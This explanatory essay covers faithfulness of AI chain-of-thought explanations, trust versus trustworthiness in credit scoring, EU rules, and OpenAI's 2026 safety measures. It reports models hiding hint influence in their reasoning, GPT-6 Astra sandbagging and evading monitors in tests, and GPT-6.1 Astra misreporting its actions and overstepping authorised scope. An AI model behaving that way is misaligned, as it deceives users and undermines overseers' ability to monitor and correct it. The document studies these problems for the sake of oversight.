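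A faithfulness rate also doesn't measure how easily a model is influenced. Qwen3.5-27B switched to the hinted answer about 45 per cent of the time and Seed-1.6-Flash about 22 per cent. If roughly 32 and 60 per cent of those switches respectively went unacknowledged, each model made an unacknowledged switch in about 14 of every 100 answers it gave with a hint, even though the two are far apart in the table.

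How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. As judged by Sonnet, they acknowledged 79 per cent of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 54 per cent of the professor's opinions, and 36 per cent of reminders of an answer the model had supposedly given before. The lower rate for opinions is worrying because people often state their own in ordinary use. An officer who writes "I think we should refuse him" may receive a list of sensible reasons for refusal that does not mention the influence of her remark.

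### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's computation is spread over many parts at once, so any short text about it must leave things out. They took written reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases, so in those cases the text had contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

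They also generated many explanations for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion and each batch had 16 explanations, this chance was close to 90 per cent for one model and below 50 per cent for two others. For hints hidden in formatting or data labels, larger batches hardly raised the chance.

The batches make the models look more open than they are to someone who reads a single explanation. If each explanation mentions the hint with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* does is

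1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With *p* at 13 per cent and *k* at 16, the chance that at least one explanation reveals the hint is 89 per cent. An officer who reads only one explanation would miss the hint 87 times in 100.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint does not make the rest of an explanation false. But an officer who wants to know that nothing improper influenced the model needs a complete explanation.

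*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also give unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without planted hints. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### What developers say about monitoring

Developers also use written reasoning to watch for misconduct. For this purpose, the reasoning can be less than fully faithful as long as it reveals enough about a bad plan for a monitor, usually another AI model, to detect it. Developers call this property monitorability. Barez and colleagues accept that monitorability has practical value, particularly on hard tasks where a model may need the written steps to reach its answer.

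OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. The model's longer safety document, quoted by Gizmodo, describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

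OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That comparison is reassuring only to the extent that the flags do not depend on what the model writes about its intentions, because less revealing text could also produce fewer flags. OpenAI says it still aims to preserve monitorability, but that developers also need ways to examine models beyond reading their written reasoning.

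Fortune (2026) reports that some outside experts worry more about where Astra's use of looped Transformers will lead. In this design, a model can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

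Users generally have access to less of a model's reasoning than the developers' monitors do. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead of the raw reasoning. The final answer may reveal even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent.

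### Can people just check the answer?

Some researchers reply that an explanation can be useful even if it does not describe how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses a patient by copying the answer from similar cases, then justifies the diagnosis with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook reasons against the patient's symptoms. This agrees with Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify an answer.

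The reply depends on the user's ability to check. Palod and colleagues deliberately tested people with little of that ability. They gave high-school graduates difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. They paid participants 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Each group had 25 people. The acceptance rates below follow from the accuracy figures they report.

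| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is persuasive but not informative. Their results are more favorable than that, because the reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. The groups were small, though, so either difference could be partly due to chance. Giving readers arguments for and against an answer looks more promising than arguing only for it. These arguments do not have to describe the model's reasoning, only give readers something to weigh.

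People who can check an AI's answer do not always act on what they find. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that shows users the evidence for claims in a language model's answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the tool, but the researchers found no significant change in how much they relied on the model.

When people do check, the reply works for one kind of contract, that this particular answer is correct. A correct derivation proves the perimeter of a triangle even if the model looked up the result. People can likewise check a computer program by running it, or a factual claim by reading its source. The reply works much less well for a credit score, which an officer can seldom verify from its explanation.

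Confirming one answer also does not justify trusting the model's next one. The doctor who confirms a copied diagnosis has good grounds for treating that patient, but the model may fail on the first patient who resembles nobody in its training data. Her successful check does not warn her of this, and the textbook explanation might lead her to expect the model to get that patient right.

Checking explanations is least useful for a contract that rules out a hidden bias. Suppose 100 loan applicants have each missed three payments and differ only in where they live, 50 in one district and 50 in another. The model refuses 40 from the first district and 20 from the second, and gives the missed payments as the reason for every refusal. An officer who checks all 60 explanations will find that the applicants did miss the payments, and that three missed payments are an acceptable reason to refuse a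 loan. The evidence of bias is in the approvals, which went to 30 people from the second district and only 10 from the first. To find it, the bank has to compare all 100 decisions, or change the district on each application and run the model again.

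## Should developers aim at trustworthiness rather than at explanations?

A bank that finds a hidden bias in its scoring model has to change the model, because a better explanation would not remove the bias. Kästner and colleagues argue more generally that developers should first build AI systems that deserve trust, since explanations do not reliably make people trust a system. Their advice is meant for requirements engineers, who turn what people want from software into a list of things it must do.

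Kästner and colleagues point out that people call for trust in AI for two reasons. A vendor may want more customers, whether or not its product deserves them. Legislators and society at large may want people to trust technology that is reliable. Kästner and colleagues write mainly for people with the second aim, and a vendor that only wants customers could ignore some of what they say.

### Control, harm and lasting trust

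A practical argument for aiming at trustworthiness is that designers should spend their effort on what they can control. The designers of a credit-scoring model choose its training data and decide how accurate it must be before it goes on sale. They have much less influence over whether a particular loan officer trusts it, which also depends on her experience with earlier software, the vendor's advertising and what her colleagues think.

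Vendors probably have more control over trust than this argument suggests, since they pay for the advertising and can make the screen look polished. Control is also a poor reason for choosing a goal. Designers have complete control over the colour of the screen, but that doesn't make it a priority. The argument needs a separate reason to think that trustworthiness matters more than trust.

Kästner and colleagues see the harm that bad systems do as a reason to aim at trustworthiness. If designers neglect it, people will either stop trusting the system in the long run or mistakenly go on trusting it, which can be devastating. They argue that a racist program that assesses defendants, for example, is much more likely to do wrong than a trustworthy one, whether or not anyone trusts it.

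That is true only if people act on its output. A judge who never looks at the program's assessments cannot be misled by them. But a judge who distrusts the program may still have to follow it. Harm therefore depends on reliance as well as on quality. Suppose a loan officer would be right about *h* of every 100 applicants on her own, the model is right about *m*, and she follows it in a share *r* of cases, without being able to tell when it is right. The model then adds

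r × (m − h)

right decisions per 100 applicants.

If *h* is 75, *m* is 80 and she follows the model 40 per cent of the time, it adds 2 right decisions. Improving the model to 84 would raise the gain to 3.6, but persuading her to follow the existing model 80 per cent of the time would raise it to 4. Here the bank would gain more by raising her confidence in the model than by improving it. If the model is right about only 70 applicants, however, following it 40 per cent of the time loses 2 right decisions, and following it 80 per cent of the time loses 4. Because the model's quality determines whether more reliance helps or harms, developers have good reason to deal with quality first, though not to ignore reliance afterwards.

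The remaining argument is that trust in a poor system will not last. People base their trust partly on experience, so a system that fails will lose the trust it gained through advertising. Users of a good system can adjust their trust to what it does well, and may come to trust it more. Lee and See observed that trust did not fully recover when reliability did, so a vendor that disappoints its users may not win them back by fixing the product.

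The sooner users see a poor system fail, the sooner they stop trusting it. A bad loan may take years to default, and by then the vendor may have sold the bank two newer versions. A careful carmaker can also lose customers because of a careless one. Hoppe, Hagemann and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles*, note that fatal accidents involving drivers who relied completely on assisted driving can cause a public scandal and damage trust in the technology generally. The industry as a whole therefore has a stronger reason to prefer trustworthy cars than any single company does, because each company bears only part of the damage from its own failures.

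### Why explanations come back in

Kästner and colleagues do not want developers to give up explanations. Their definition of trustworthiness requires good reason to believe that the system works properly, and developers can supply that reason along with the system. One way to do so is to explain the system accurately, because it is often easier to judge how well something works if you understand it.

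Kästner and colleagues stress that this is a theoretical claim about what would justify a belief. An experiment in which explanations fail to raise trust does not refute it, because people may have a good reason to trust a system and not act on it. But if an experiment shows that officers who read an explanation cannot tell a sound model from a faulty one, the explanation has not given them much reason to trust the model. Kästner and colleagues leave it to later research which explanations can justify a belief that a system works properly, and under what conditions.

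The word "accurate" also rules out many explanations. Explanations that hid a bail model's use of race led law students to trust it, but gave them no good reason to do so. Sound test results can also justify the belief, so a developer could accept all three arguments and still spend nothing on explanations. Whether it should depends on what the people who use the system, or are affected by its decisions, need to find out.

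### What the advice leaves open

"Works properly" is too vague to serve as a goal, as Kästner and colleagues admit. Engineers in older fields have the same difficulty. According to Hoppe and colleagues, ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable under society's moral concepts, but does not explain how engineers should identify such risks. Writing contracts solves part of the problem by replacing "works properly" with requirements a vendor can test, such as that a model is right about 85 of every 100 self-employed applicants.

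Contracts cannot solve the whole problem, because a system that works properly must also be free of faults that nobody listed, such as unfairness. The best a vendor can do is let other people, including those the system makes decisions about, propose contracts it did not think of.

The definition also weakens the argument from control. If trustworthiness includes what a particular person would have good reason to believe, designers only partly control it. The vendor can give its test results to an officer who understands them, but they are of very little use to an applicant who has never seen them and has good reason to doubt the bank. Kästner and colleagues reply that designers still have considerable control, since they can prepare different justifications for different people. But the applicant needs evidence from someone other than the bank or the vendor, and the most a designer can do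 is make it possible for others to collect it.

A trustworthy system may also go unused. In a German market survey of 1,000 people that Hoppe and colleagues cite, about half said they would not use an autonomous vehicle or were unsure, for instance when asked about public transport. The American Automobile Association found that 85 per cent of 1,107 Americans surveyed were afraid of self-driving technology or unsure about it. Few of the respondents had tried the technology, so these surveys do not show how many people would refuse a ride. But Hoppe and colleagues report that a negative attitude to the technology can outweigh a belief that it is useful. They compare this to people dismissing evidence about a vaccine because they distrust the governments and media that recommend it.

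Hoppe and colleagues want explainability to close the gap. They think engineers measure trustworthiness by technical properties, while passengers judge a car by its abilities, benevolence and integrity, much as Mayer and colleagues describe people judging each other. A car that explained itself in a way suited to each passenger could connect these two kinds of assessment. They also warn against using knowledge of how passengers judge cars to manipulate people into buying them. An explanation could plausibly reassure a nervous passenger who wonders why the car has stopped in the middle of the road, but experiments give little reason to expect explanations to overcome a settled dislike of self-driving cars. Kästner and colleagues can accept all of this, because they want systems to be trusted as well as trustworthy, and by the formula above even a perfect model adds nothing if nobody follows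 it.

People also need explanations for purposes that have little to do with trust. A bank might refuse someone a loan because its model counted another customer's missed payments as his. If the bank tells him this, he can show that the payments are not his. Knowing only that the model is usually accurate, he could complain but would not know what to correct. The explanation also has to be faithful, because if the refusal was really due to his postcode, he could clear up the missed payments and still not get the loan.

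A contract could count explanation as part of working properly, by requiring that every refused applicant receive the real reason in time to dispute it. The aim would still be trustworthiness, but the system would have to explain its decisions well as part of its job.

### One contract from start to finish

The model in the running example is right about only 65 of every 100 self-employed applicants. To fix this, a bank could start by requiring the model to correctly predict whether an applicant would repay over the next two years for at least 85 of every 100.

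The developers first have to find out why the model does badly. Suppose a feature attribution shows that the model treats a missing payslip as an income of zero. Self-employed people have no payslips, so the model underestimates what they earn. The developers then retrain it on tax returns. The explanation has helped them find the fault before any officer sees the new model, but only a test can show whether retraining fixed it.

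The test needs applicants whose outcomes the bank knows, which excludes nearly everyone it refused. One solution is to lend small sums to a random sample of people whom the model would reject, and see who repays. The test also needs enough applicants. If the model is right about a share *p* of *n* applicants, the vendor can be fairly confident that the true rate is at least 85 per cent if

p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n) ≥ 0.85.

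If the model answers 88 out of 100 questions correctly, the left side is about 0.83, so we can't yet conclude that the model meets the requirement. If it answers 352 out of 400 correctly, which is the same percentage, the left side is about 0.853 and the model passes.

The vendor then has to record what it did. The record should include the model's version, where the applicants came from and when they applied, and the result along with the failures. It should also list what would make the result out of date, such as a new version or a change in the tax rules. Otherwise, an officer could easily trust a careful report on a model the bank no longer uses.

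An independent auditor guards against models that passed a test by luck, which honest paperwork can hide. A model whose true accuracy is 84 per cent breaks the contract, but would pass this test about once in 40 attempts. If the vendor builds 20 such versions, tests each on a fresh sample and sells the one with the best result, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The auditor should therefore take the version the vendor chose, check that it is the one the bank runs, and test it on new applicants. A model with 84 per cent accuracy would then have only about a one in 40 chance of passing the auditor's test.

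Finally, the bank tells the officer and the applicant about the model. The officer sees a note beside each self-employed applicant's score with the date of the last audit, the result (the model was right about 88 of 100 such applicants), and advice on what to look at when a case seems doubtful. The applicant learns that the bank used a model, what counted most against him, and how to ask an officer to look again. The auditor repeats the test every year, and the bank stops using the score for self-employed people if the model fails the test.

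### What European rules require

This contract covers only a small part of what the European Union expects of trustworthy AI. The 2019 guidelines of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group list seven requirements, and each raises a different question about the bank's model.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | A question it raises for the bank |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Can an officer overrule the score, and does she have time to? |
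| Technical robustness and safety | Is the model still accurate for self-employed people? |
| Privacy and data governance | Does the vendor have a right to use these tax returns, and are they correct? |
| Transparency | Can the bank say how the model arrived at a score? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Does the model wrongly refuse people in one group more often? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Does it cut whole districts off from credit? |
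| Accountability | Who answers for a wrong refusal, and who can audit the model? |

In the guidelines, explainability comes under transparency and is therefore one part of trustworthiness. Hoppe and colleagues report that VDE, the German professional association of electrical engineers, similarly defines trustworthiness as a combination of ten properties, including explainability, safety, privacy and robustness. Neither list covers what to do when the requirements conflict, for example when the most accurate model is the hardest to explain.

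The guidelines are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes some of this legally binding. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

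The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus had come into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products such as machinery. The oversight duty will therefore apply to the bank's model from December 2027. It is less clear when an applicant can use the right to an explanation under Article 86. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the right depends on a system being high-risk, so the postponement may delay it in practice.

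The two articles use explanations for different purposes. Under Article 14, the officer has to understand the model well enough to catch its errors, which people in experiments often fail to do even when given explanations. A law can ensure that she is able to overrule the score, but not that she does so in the right cases. Article 86 is easier to fulfil, because the applicant only has to learn enough to see whether the bank has made a mistake about him. The independent audit in the example would go further than the Act, which allows the provider of a credit-scoring system to assess its own compliance.

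### A model that OpenAI held back

Contracts are harder to write and test for AI agents, which take actions as well as giving answers. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not go ahead with the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

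In *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Mint relays The Wall Street Journal's original report that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI calls the second problem one of "scope authorization".

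Reports differ on whether the decision was final. The Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called it a delay. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

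The decision fits Kästner and colleagues' advice well. OpenAI had a more capable model that customers would probably have liked, and it did not try to win their trust by explaining the model's behaviour. But the case also counts against Kästner and colleagues' argument from control. The developers made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task, but it got worse at respecting limits. Jain described a trade-off between the two. OpenAI fully controlled whether to release the model, but designers may have more control over trustworthiness than over trust and still be unable to get the behaviour they want.

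### Evidence that an agent stays within its limits

GPT-6.1 Astra broke the contract, which was roughly to do only what the user had authorised and to report truthfully what it did. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a train ticket and the website rejects her card. An agent that gives up at once does too little, but one that finds her employer's card number in an old email and pays with that exceeds its authority, even though she gets her ticket.

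A useful test therefore has to block the permitted route and leave a forbidden one open, since an agent is unlikely to overstep when the permitted route works. Testers also need tasks that the agent should finish without asking, because an agent that asked for permission at every step would never exceed its authority, but nobody would want to use it. The honesty part of the contract is easier to test, because testers can compare the agent's report with a log of its actions.

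The contract also needs to set a limit on how often the model may fail, because a model can be much better than the last one and still fail too often. Jain described the faults by comparison with an earlier model, and CBS News' account gives neither a failure rate nor the rate that would have been acceptable. The evidence for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was also comparative. OpenAI reported that it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and the simulation of coding tasks also compared it only with Sol.

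Even a perfect test result would leave some doubt. If an agent completed 54,000 tasks without overstepping, the rule of thumb for trials without failures would still allow a true violation rate of up to one in 18,000. At a million tasks a day, that could mean about 55 violations daily. The doubt grows if the agent can recognise a simulation. Developers therefore also need to monitor agents after release. OpenAI says that it monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools. A monitoring record is good evidence only if the monitor would have caught most violations. This has to be tested separately, for instance by planting known violations and counting how many the monitor finds.

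### Safety cases

Someone has to combine this evidence and decide whether it is enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured argument, open to challenge and defence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presented it as one way for developers of the most advanced AI to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

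OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day of the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

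The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, track whether it recognises tests, and halt when this recognition passes a set level. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, that each of them should be able to veto the training run, and that those in charge of the run should answer for the case in their performance reviews.

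These rules would make it harder for a company to lower its standards without anyone noticing, since the people who approve a run have to say in advance what would count against it. They also give the people who supervise the training a personal reason to care about safety. But the managers all work for the same company and want its models to succeed, so their vetoes are a weaker check than they would be if the reviewers were independent. The guidelines also cover only training, so they would not have required a safety case for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra to customers, which is when a user's contract matters most. By November OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before it reaches the public.

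### Outside evaluators

A safety case that a developer writes and approves by itself gives people a reason to trust the system only if they already trust the developer. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training. Transluce's work is most relevant to cases like GPT-6.1 Astra, because an agent that oversteps in a way no test covers would appear to have kept its contract.

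Apollo Research, the fourth, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
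- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims resemble the outline of a safety case, and they depend on one another. If monitors could not detect the reasoning, finding no attempts during internal use would be much weaker evidence, because the monitors might have missed one. This was already a weakness for GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's.

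How much the evaluators add depends on what they can see and publish. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve the teams' members and choose which staff they speak to. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

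The terms for publication are better than the terms for access. Apollo Research will publish two reports, including the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Readers can then at least see where evidence is missing, which they could not do if the company published only a favourable summary.

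There is already some evidence that outsiders find weaknesses that a company misses. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a three-week trial in the summer. OpenAI says it has since fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes. Similarly, if an auditor found a flaw in the bank's model and the bank fixed it, the auditor would have to test the model again before anyone had good grounds for relying on the fix.

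Nobody outside OpenAI can yet require it to prove that its safeguards are adequate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that companies should have to do this each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor what a model does. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.
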